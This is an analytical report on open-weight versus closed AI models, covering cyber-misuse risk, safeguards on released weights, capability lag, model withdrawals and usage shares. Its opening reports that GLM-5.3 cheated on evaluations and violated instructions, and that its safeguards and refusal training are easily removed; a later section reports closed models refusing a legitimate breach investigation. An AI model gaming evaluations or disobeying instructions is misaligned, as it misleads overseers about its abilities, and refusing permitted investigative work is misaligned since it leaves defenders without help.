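An October test supports part of Anthropic's case. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the testing company Irregular saw the model succeed at multistage attacks and, in separate evaluations, violate its instructions. Cheating complicates the assessment because it can raise a model's score above its actual skill.

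The marginal risk of GLM-5.3 depends heavily on the baseline. On an internal Anthropic test of 100 difficult tasks, it succeeded at 4%, while Mythos, the best closed model, succeeded at 6%. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all scored zero. GLM-5.3 therefore offered nothing new compared with Mythos, but it showed an ability that these other downloadable models had not. The downloadable models are the better baseline because most attackers had no access to Mythos. However, four successes are too few to measure the difference precisely.

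Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can use the same ability. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, describes how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused to help its author's team with security work. Hugging Face had run into the same problem in July and turned to GLM-5.2. Anthropic instead vets defenders and gives those it admits a strong closed model. Its partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, so this can work for the organisations it admits. But an independent programmer who maintains widely used software may never be admitted, and an open model helps that person most.

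Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it and users install the fix. Zhang notes that an attacker has to succeed only once while a defender has to guard every route, and cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term. The case for releasing a model like GLM-5.3 would therefore be strongest if defenders got a long head start. Anthropic's partners had several months with Mythos Preview before a comparable open model appeared. Two weeks with GLM-5.3 was probably too short for much of the world's software to benefit.

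### A framework for open models, and which safeguards last

Tse and colleagues published their framework in November, after this dispute, and it is more specific about open weights than Google's. They want labs to test what a well-resourced misuser could extract from the weights, and to set lower danger thresholds than they would for an API. They also want labs to consider how well society could absorb the harm. Better software defences or screening of synthetic DNA orders could make an otherwise too dangerous model acceptable. They give no formula for combining these judgements, so two labs could follow the framework and disagree about the same model.

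They also propose matching the amount of testing to how capable a model is compared with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them should get the most intensive checks, and one well below them can have lighter ones. That saves small labs unnecessary work, but closed models keep improving, so a model well below the best of them in 2027 might be more dangerous than anything available in 2025. They partly correct for this by asking labs to review the cumulative effect of successive releases.

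The paper presents GLM-5.3's staged release as an example of good procedure. Z.ai helped write the paper, so this is not an independent endorsement. Z.ai followed several of the recommended steps, but Anthropic could still get past the safeguards easily. A lab can therefore follow a sensible procedure without having protections that work.

The evidence for individual protections is uneven:

| Measure | Evidence that it works after the weights are public |
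|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material before training | In experiments, models resisted later misuse training far better than models patched afterwards, with no loss on unrelated tasks |
| Training a model to refuse or "forget" | People can often undo it with little further training |
| Making the model harder to modify | Promising, but researchers have not made it reliable |
| Separate filters for requests and answers | Users can switch them off, though they help prevent accidental misuse |
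| Leaving out a removable part of the model | Demonstrated only at small scale |
| Encryption or locks in the hardware | Not demonstrated on frontier models |
| Hidden marks that identify a model or its output | Help to trace copies, but people can remove them with some effort |

Removing dangerous material from the training data is the only method with good experimental support as a lasting barrier. It can stop a model from learning a fact, but not from using that fact if someone supplies it later in a document or through a search tool. Removing only some of the material may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biology-related sources when it trained gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such reduction.

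Filtering training data also seems less likely to work for hacking. A lab can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful general model, but a good programming model has to understand how software fails. GLM-5.3's skill at building attacks grew out of training to find flaws, a task defenders want models to do.

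## How far do open models trail closed ones?

An open model can replace a closed one only for tasks it does well enough. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open model matching it, so it gives a rough idea of what a developer gives up by switching. Most estimates for 2026 fall between two and seven months. They differ partly because open models do better on some tests than others, and partly because researchers calculate the lag differently.

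### How researchers measure the lag

The simplest way to measure the lag is to take an open model's score on a test, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the time between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with Artificial Analysis' index. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60. The lag can therefore be short even when the difference in ability is large, if closed models have just improved quickly.

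The lag also grows every day until a better open model comes out. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, tracks open releases against one fixed version of an Artificial Analysis index. According to a Japanese summary of Gigazine's report on his project, when Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, it was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. By 3 December 2026 the lag was 93 days, though neither score had changed. Measuring only on release days therefore understates the average lag.

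Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, instead averaged the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than it.

Kimi K2.6, for example, which Moonshot released on 20 April, scores 151.6. That puts it between GPT-5, released in August 2025 (150.0), and Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November (153.5). By these scores alone, K2.6 was five months behind. But its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 148.4 to 159.3, so it might be as good as Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch allows for this by recalculating the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least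 5% of these recalculations.

This rule favours open models and gives an average lag of four months. If Epoch requires the open model's actual score to be higher, the average rises to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's previous study found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so open models were not catching up in early 2026.

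### The main estimates

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, studied hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network in a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled, and on average it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or failed to keep track of a long task. In 2025, AISI measured lags of six to ten months.

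Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. Hugging Face's autumn report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), was published on 30 November. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI*, 2026), the report puts the lag at two to five months, using a composite ranking from AI World. Two more specialised results, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, are less favourable to open models.

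| Source | What it compares | Date of data or publication | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks combined | January–May 2026 | 4 (6 by the stricter rule) |
| AISI | Hacking | Open models from April and June 2026 | 4–7 |
| Mozilla | Length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 |
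| Reynolds | AI World's composite ranking | November 2026 | 2–5 |
| Raschka | A fixed general index | May 2024–December 2026 | About 2–6, at release |

The general estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because composite rankings tend to use the same well-known benchmarks. The lag also varies a good deal between models. In Raschka's data, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it came out, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind.

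Forecasts of the lag have been inaccurate. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) drew a straight line through two years of lags on Artificial Analysis' index and projected that the lag would reach zero around 3 December. On that day, Raschka's tracker still showed the best open model three months behind closed models.

In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of tighter chip controls and better defences against distillation. It noted that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis' index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. At the start of September, the best open model had been just three points behind the leader. The gap widened partly because closed models had improved. But Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests since then, adding some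 on which Chinese models do worse, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. A fixed index like Raschka's avoids this problem, though its older tests may become too easy to separate the best models.

### What a lag means for the length of tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can handle. It times tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and a model's 50% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. This makes it possible to turn a lag in months into a difference in ability. If the horizon of closed models doubles every *d* months and open models are *L* months behind, closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of

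2^(L/d)

Mozilla estimates that the horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months reduces the horizon by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, so an open model 4.4 months behind it would manage about 6.9 hours. The same lag hurts a developer more when progress is faster. If the doubling time were four months, the factor would be 2^1.1, or about 2.1, and the open model would manage only 5.6 hours.

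Even if the lag stays constant, the difference in hours grows. By Mozilla's figures, the closed model is ahead by about 5 hours when its horizon is 12 hours, and by about 10 hours when its horizon is 24.

Mozilla oversimplifies when it concludes that open and closed models are both good enough for tasks under eight hours and that neither is good enough past twelve. A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half of its 12-hour tasks and some much shorter ones, so a developer who needs reliable results has to give either kind of model shorter tasks.

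Mozilla also finds that the horizon of open models is doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but it would be unwise to plan on that given Doubleword's forecast.

### Why the true lag may be longer

Labs can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks without making it equally good at other work. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and thinks open-model developers may tune more aggressively for the public ones. Epoch's index relies on public results, so it probably understates how far open models trail closed ones.

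Distillation could have a similar effect. A distilled model may match the original on common requests but be weak wherever it had few answers to copy. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's results in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. K3 was close to the best closed models on general indexes. But on ExploitBench, which in this test used 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine, it was far behind the leading American models, though ahead of GLM-5.2. Closed models often refuse hacking requests, which would leave a distilled model with few examples to learn from. This explanation is a guess, and Moonshot may instead have put less work into K3's hacking ability.

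An average can also hide the weakness that matters to a particular developer. Mozilla cites a test in which models must find several facts in a million-token text. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. On professional knowledge work, Fable 5 led K3 by 92 points on a chess-style rating, which means graders would prefer its work about 63% of the time. K3 was only half a point behind GPT-5.6 Sol on command-line tasks, and it entered a ranking of website code in first place. A developer who searches long legal files may therefore have a strong reason to use a closed model, while one who builds websites may have none. Most of these scores come from the companies that sell the models.

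All these estimates also leave out closed models that labs have built but not released. Suppose a lab finishes a model two months before releasing it, and an open model matches it four months after the release. The public lag is four months, but the open lab is six months behind. Epoch acknowledges this problem and points out that labs hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The omission matters little to developers, who can't buy an unreleased model, but it matters more to a government that wants to know how far ahead the leading labs are.

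When an open lab announces a model before publishing its weights, a study that counts from the announcement makes the lag look too short. Raschka counts from the day the weights come out, which is the right date for anyone who wants to run the model. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that the analyst firm RedMonk finds the delay between announcement and weights has been getting longer overall, and that the reasons for it are shifting from safety reviews to business.

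### Why open models may be better than they look

A model's score on long tasks depends partly on its harness, the software that gives it tools and keeps it working through many steps. Closed labs can design the harness and the model together, while outside testers may run an open model in a harness that doesn't suit it. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Mozilla notes that the index scores for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are for complete products with fallbacks rather than single models. One software engineering test in Hugging Face's report makes the comparison fairer by running every model in the same harness. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both solved 69% of the test's tasks.

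Most estimates also ignore price. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

These are the labs' advertised prices from the summer. DeepSeek has since raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times, but even at 4.6 times the old cost, its model would do the task for about $1.30.

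Developers can make up for some of a cheaper model's weakness by running it more than once. Suppose a closed model succeeds 70% of the time and costs $15 per attempt, while an open one succeeds 50% of the time and costs $6. Two attempts with the open model cost $12, and at least one succeeds 75% of the time if the failures are independent. The developer also needs an easy way to tell which attempt worked. Programmers can often run tests on the code, but a firm that uses a model to write legal advice usually has no comparable check.

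### The lag of a model a small firm can run

The estimates so far are for the best open models, most of which are too large for a small firm to run itself. In September 2026, Mozilla compared the best scores on Artificial Analysis' index for different amounts of hardware. The best model a developer could run on one server was ten points below the top, and the best on a single graphics card was 23 points below. For comparison, GLM-5.2 had been nine points behind Fable 5 in June.

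Nobody seems to have published a lag in months for models of this size, but the available scores allow a rough estimate. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Qwen3.5 27B, which fits on one card, the same score as the much larger DeepSeek V3.2. On Epoch AI's index, V3.2 is slightly below OpenAI's o3, a closed model from April 2025. Qwen was therefore about a year behind the closed frontier that month, while K2.6 was about five months behind by the same kind of comparison. The estimate combines two indexes and ignores their margins of error, so the true lag could easily be several months longer or shorter.

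The largest Gemma 4 scored three points below Qwen, so it was probably a little further behind closed models than Qwen was. Google had not replaced it by December, and closed models kept improving, so by then it may have been about 20 months behind. A firm willing to switch to newer small models from other labs, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, can probably do better.

Whether such a lag matters depends on the job. RedMonk argues that developers should ask whether a model is good enough for practical work, and suggests the Claude and ChatGPT models of November 2025 as one possible threshold. It thinks open models reached that level in April 2026, or July at the latest. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, likewise judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Both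 models are far too large for a single card. If small models stay about a year behind, a firm with one card would have to wait until around November 2026 for a model that meets RedMonk's threshold. Further progress by closed labs wouldn't make that model worse at the firm's job, though a competitor with a better model may still win its customers.

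## What happens when a closed provider withdraws or restricts a model?

Developers who rely on a closed model need to know how easily they could lose it and how much warning they would get. Four cases show different risks of this dependence. In 2026 Google retired two widely used Gemini models, and a US government order interrupted access to two Claude models. OpenAI threatened to stop supplying a large customer, and closed models refused to help the victim of a break-in investigate it.

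| Case | Notice | Part of dependence | Did open weights help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google retires Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | 29 days after the final announcement | Unchanged behaviour | No, because Google kept the weights |
| Anthropic suspends Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None | Continued availability | Only for work a weaker model could do |
| OpenAI plans to stop supplying Cursor | 76 days | Permitted use (who may buy) | Partly |
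| Closed models refuse Hugging Face's requests | None | Permitted use (what a customer may ask) | Yes |

### The retirement of Gemini 2.5

Google released the stable versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash on 17 June 2025. A developer who used both in a live product asked about their retirement in a post on Google's forum, *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models for gemini-2.5-flash and gemini-2.5-pro*. At the time, Google's notice listed the retirement date as 17 June 2026. The developer wanted to migrate early, but the newer models were still previews, which Google can withdraw at short notice.

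By 1 June 2026, Google's *Gemini deprecations* page listed 16 October instead. Google said this was the earliest possible date and promised to announce the exact one in advance. Its recommended replacement for 2.5 Pro was still a preview.

Some developers lost access while Google's documentation still gave the October date. In the forum thread *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, a developer reported that Google's API had refused requests from a new project. Another got the same refusal on a paid account after losing access to an older account. Someone replying on Google's behalf said the company was keeping its limited capacity for people who had already used the 2.5 models. The reply probably dates from before 21 July, because it recommends a Flash-Lite model that Google superseded that day. Google first mentioned the restriction in its release notes on 18 September,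 where it also wrote that the 2.5 models were "not deprecated".

Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash on 2 November. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes software companies' announcements, from 1 December Google sent requests for 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash and requests for 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and charged the newer models' prices. The smaller 2.5 Flash-Lite stayed available.

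Developers had known for months that the models would be withdrawn, and both stayed available for five and a half months after the first shutdown date. But the changing dates made planning difficult. Firms that hurried to meet the June deadline did the work earlier than they needed to, and those that relied on the September note later had 29 days to do it.

Rerouting prevents a sudden outage, but a different model now answers developers' requests. Suppose a firm had tested 2.5 Pro on a thousand invoices and designed its checks around that model's usual mistakes. The firm would have to repeat the tests, because the new model may make different mistakes. It might not notice the change if nobody there had read the announcement. Some requests could also fail, because the newer models no longer accept certain settings, such as those that control how random the answers are. They also don't let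 developers write the opening of the model's reply.

Several people in the forum thread disputed Google's claim that the newer models were of equivalent quality. One wrote that many users would pay a premium to keep the original 2.5 Pro. Complaints from a few devoted users don't show that the new models were worse for most work. But a developer who had built on an open model in 2025 could have kept it and wouldn't have needed to decide by December whether a newer model was as good.

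### Publishing a model when it retires

In a forum post headed *Proposal*, an independent developer from the Netherlands asked Google to publish the weights of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash under a restrictive licence for research and preservation when it shut the models down. Google would no longer pay to run them, and the people who ran them would become responsible for their safe use. The developer also expected Google to earn goodwill from people who had spent thousands of hours working with Gemini 2.5.

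The argument about cost is reasonable. Google had restricted the models because it was short of capacity, and every user who moved to their own machines would free some capacity. But Google presumably wanted those users to move to a newer model and keep paying, and a free copy of 2.5 Pro would let some of them keep using the older model instead.

The argument about responsibility is weaker. A licence can make users legally responsible for what they do, but it can't stop the public from blaming the company that trained the model. Publishing the weights of 2.5 Pro would probably add little risk, since people can already download stronger models. Even so, Google would first have to test what someone could train the model to do.

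The proposed licence also wouldn't have helped most of the developers who complained. They used Gemini 2.5 for business, which a research licence would presumably forbid, and many might not have had enough hardware to run 2.5 Pro. The licence would have suited researchers better, because they could have kept repeating experiments on a model Google no longer served.

The full title of the post also mentions escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy and releases it only under agreed conditions. The developer doesn't explain how this would work for a model. One version would let approved researchers send requests to the stored model without receiving the weights, which Google did not publish. This would keep Google's techniques private, but somebody would have to pay for the machines to run it.

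### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. According to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), anyone could use Fable, but Anthropic limited Mythos to the partners in its Glasswing programme. Customers lost access to both models within days.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. The directive told the company to suspend access to the two models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It gave no details of the security concern behind it. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

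Anthropic disabled the models for every customer, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. It probably could not reliably check each user's nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls for checking users' nationality.

Customers got no notice of the suspension and no date for its end. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration in the cybersecurity and tech industries. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, which the order didn't cover, or switch to another lab. The interruption was brief, and few products can have depended on models that were only days old. The same order would have harmed customers far more if the model had been on sale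 for a year.

A developer already running an open model on its own machines could have kept working through an order like this. But no open model in June was as good as Fable 5. GLM-5.2 could have replaced it for easier tasks, while a developer who had chosen Fable for the hardest tasks would have done better with another closed model. Open weights also don't protect developers from a law that bans the use of a model.

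### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a code editor that offers models from several labs. Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026. SpaceX also owns xAI, which competes with OpenAI.

Two weeks later, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it intended to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November. Cursor's contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI chose the latest date the contract allowed, but it would not supply new models in the meantime, including its forthcoming Astra.

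OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It claimed that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. SpaceX now owns both Twitter and xAI. Rivalry may also have been a reason, since Cursor and SpaceX's AI division had released a model together in July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026).

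Cursor's users had several ways to prepare for losing access to OpenAI's models through the editor. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that they could connect their own OpenAI account to Cursor and pay OpenAI directly. That would cover chat and agent requests but not autocomplete or background agents. They could also install OpenAI's coding extension or switch to another lab's model. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* adds that they could reach OpenAI's models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud.

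Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", but that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its user traffic. Cursor had a reason to play down the loss. Still, a product that already offers models from several labs can cope with losing one more easily than a product built around a single model.

Cursor had also trained its own coding model, Composer 2, on top of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, which relays a CNBC report. OpenAI couldn't take Composer 2 away and Moonshot couldn't recall Kimi's weights, so open weights gave Cursor a fallback. It is unclear how much of a fallback they provided, because Truell's figure doesn't show how the other 95% of traffic divided between Composer and closed models such as Claude.

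Building on Kimi left Cursor exposed to political pressure instead. Cursor told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models. In their report, the committees recommended banning such models from federal computer systems and from work on federal contracts. Under such a rule, Cursor could keep the K2.5 weights but still lose government customers by using them. Moving to a newer Kimi model might create another problem, because SpaceX's revenue may exceed the threshold in K3's licence.

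The cutoff never happened. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended Cursor's access on 12 November without setting a new deadline. SpaceX changed Cursor's name to Grok Build on 30 November. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX that keeps OpenAI's models in the editor and adds the GPT-6 family, including Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, a Reuters report, also reports stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

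OpenAI did not explain its change of mind. Clubic relays TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing and that SpaceX hoped to rent data-centre capacity to OpenAI, but nothing confirms either. The editor's users had no part in the negotiation that decided the result, and for three months they couldn't know which models the product would offer in the new year.

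### Hugging Face's investigation

According to Nvidia, closed AI services blocked part of Hugging Face's investigation into the July 2026 break-in at the company. This can happen to any customer in good standing, because an investigator has to show a model the attacker's commands and ask what they do.

No provider had retired a model or closed an account, so Hugging Face received no advance announcement. It could have reworded its requests, asked a provider for an exemption or done the work by hand. But it had thousands of actions to examine, and an exemption might have come too late. It reportedly ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead.

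Open weights solved Hugging Face's problem more completely than they would have solved any of the others. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job, and no outside company could block the analysis. Because Hugging Face ran the model itself, it could also keep its records of the attack private. Such records may contain passwords or customers' data.

But few victims could do the same at short notice. Hugging Face works with open models every day and had the staff and hardware to run one. A small firm would probably have had to send its records to a hosting provider.

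The weak safeguards that CAISI found in GLM-5.2 probably helped Hugging Face, but they also make the model useful to criminals. Stricter refusals would hinder some attackers, but they would also obstruct some investigators if the model can't distinguish between the two.

### Why providers retire models, and how much notice they give

Providers have practical reasons to retire old models. A model takes up memory on expensive chips for as long as the provider offers it, even when few people use it. Suppose a provider keeps ten old models, each on two sets of 16 chips in case one set fails. If those 320 chips are busy only 5% of the time, 16 chips running a single model could in principle do all the work. Google's explanation that it was short of capacity is therefore believable. Engineers also have to keep old models working as the surrounding software changes, and an old model may lack newer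 safeguards.

Notice periods vary widely. In the table below, the OpenAI dates come from TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), and the others come from Google's release notes and Releasebot's copies of them.

| Model | Announced in 2026 | Takes effect | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 | 11 June | 11 December | 6 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18 February | 1 June | 103 days |
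| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | 2 November | 1 December | 29 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 December | 15 December | 14 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 26 February | 9 March | 11 days |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 October | 8 October | None |

Google gave the least notice for models that it replaced with similar ones. It sends Argon's users to Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the same API and price per token. Developers shouldn't need to rewrite anything, though Carbon may use more tokens on a hard task and so cost more. Gemini 3.7 Flash had been on sale for only 56 days when Google redirected its users to 3.8 Flash, which is very little time for a firm that tests each model for weeks before using it in a product.

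OpenAI gives its customers longer but doesn't redirect their requests. After the shutdown date, requests for GPT-5 return an error. Customers' fine-tuned versions stop working the same day, so they have to repeat that training on another model, whereas developers who fine-tune an open model can keep the result.

A model's retirement can raise or lower a developer's costs. At the prices TecAdmin lists, a firm that sends GPT-5 mini 100 million tokens a month and gets 20 million back pays $65. OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Terra as the replacement, which would cost $200. GPT-6 Luna would cost $20, and the firm might find it good enough. Newer models are also usually more capable, so many developers gain from a move they wouldn't have chosen.

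Buying a model through a second cloud company can reduce the disruption from a withdrawal. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) notes that Amazon and Google set their own retirement schedules for the Claude models they host, so a model may last longer on one cloud than on another. A second seller also helps if a developer has a dispute with the first. A second seller probably wouldn't have helped with Fable 5, because the government's order concerned access to the model rather than one company's service.

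Developers can also negotiate for longer notice. Cursor's contract entitled it to at most 76 days' warning after a change of owner, less than half the notice OpenAI gave all GPT-5 users. A company that expects to be bought, or whose owner competes with its supplier, has good reason to ask for more.

Providers offer trusted-user programmes, such as Google's Fairwind and Anthropic's Glasswing, for customers whose legitimate work looks dangerous. A company in Hugging Face's position would need to join before an attack, since it could hardly wait for approval during one. Members can still lose access to a model. Anthropic had already vetted the Glasswing partners using Mythos 5, but they lost it on 12 June along with everyone else.

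## Have open releases made developers less dependent on a few providers?

By late 2026 open models handled a large share of the work that developers can easily move between labs, but most company spending on AI models still went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Open releases have given developers more choice of providers and made routine work cheaper, but they have done less for developers who need the strongest models. Many developers who switched to open models now rely on a few Chinese labs, and nearly everyone relies on the companies that own the chips.

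### What the usage figures cover

The most widely quoted figures come from gateways, services that pass developers' requests on to many models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter, the leading gateway, stayed below 30% in 2025. The share then roughly doubled, to about 60% in late September 2026, according to Walker's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*. Walker is OpenRouter's head of insights, so he knows the data well but also has an interest in promoting its marketplace. The venture investor Tunguz gives 69.1% for a single snapshot, counting only the tokens he could label as open or closed.

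Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a similar gateway. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that open models handled 28.4% of the gateway's tokens on 24 June and a record 62% on 22 August. Their monthly shares were 29% in June, 36% in July and 56% in August. Vercel's June and July figures include only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai running their own models. They probably understate open models' share because they exclude, for example, a Qwen model or a copy of Kimi on an American host.

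Gateways handle a small and unusual part of the market. NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax* reports that OpenRouter handled 47.1 trillion tokens a week in mid-June. Pichai reported 22 billion tokens a minute for Google's API alone that quarter, which would be about 222 trillion a week. A firm that has settled on one closed lab usually calls the lab's API directly, so it doesn't appear in gateway figures. Firms that run open models on their own machines don't appear either, but they are probably a much smaller group.

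Hugging Face's download counts have a different problem, which is that most downloads are of models that don't compete with Gemini or Claude. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026) reports that 1.5% of the site's model pages account for 99.2% of downloads. One old model that helps software search text had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, more than Google had counted for the whole Gemma family since 2024. No model published in 2026 made the top 25, and models above 70 billion parameters accounted for 3% of that year's downloads. Developers clearly depend on small open models, but they did long before Kimi K3 came out.

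For large firms, the most detailed source is Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on companies' AI spending. Menlo, which has a stake in Anthropic, commissioned a survey of about 400 American decision-makers that September. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, relays the main result that open models' share of American companies' tokens rose from 11% to 19% over a year, while the open models' share of spending on models fell from 6% to 4%.

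Those two figures largely resolve the conflicting evidence on whether companies were giving up on open models. Some of the more pessimistic reports describe an earlier period. Demirer and colleagues found that open models lost share on OpenRouter between August and December 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* covers an early 2026 survey of 100 technology chiefs, in which more than a third preferred closed models and that preference was growing. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out months later. The fall that Menlo found in 2026 was in spending, not use. According to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), companies used 22.5 times as many open-model tokens as a year earlier and 12.1 times as many closed-model tokens.

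Payment records provide a check on gateways and surveys. Ramp, which issues business payment cards, looked for payments to platforms that serve many models, most of them open. Econ Lab's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) reports that 5.8% of the businesses that paid for any AI in June 2026 used such a platform, up from 4.5% in January. Of the platform users, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Only about 0.2% of AI-buying businesses, or one in 480, used a platform and paid neither lab. The true number is higher because the method misses companies that rent open models through an ordinary cloud bill, but firms that have replaced closed models altogether still seem rare.

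Individual developers are keener on open models. In a Mozilla survey, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The most common complaints were the cost of computing (27%), security or compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%). Only 17% said the models weren't good enough.

### Why token share is not spending share

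Open tokens are cheap, so a large share of tokens can bring in a small share of the money. If open models carry a fraction *q* of tokens, and an open token costs *r* times as much as a closed one, their share of spending is

qr / (qr + 1 − q)

If an open token costs a tenth as much as a closed one, Tunguz's 69% of tokens would account for only about 18% of spending. At 10 cents per open token and a dollar per closed token, 69 open tokens would cost $6.90 and 31 closed tokens would cost $31, so open models would receive $6.90 of the $37.90 total. Real tokens cost far less, but only the price ratio affects the result.

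The tenth is an assumption. Where a source gives both shares, the formula can be turned round to find the price ratio it implies.

| Data | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending | Implied price of an open token relative to a closed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 69% | 18% | 10% (assumed) |
| OpenRouter, late September 2026 | About 60% | 26% | 23% |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | Just under 4% | 10% |
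| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% | 17% |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% | 13% |
| Menlo, September 2026 | 19% | 4% | 18% |

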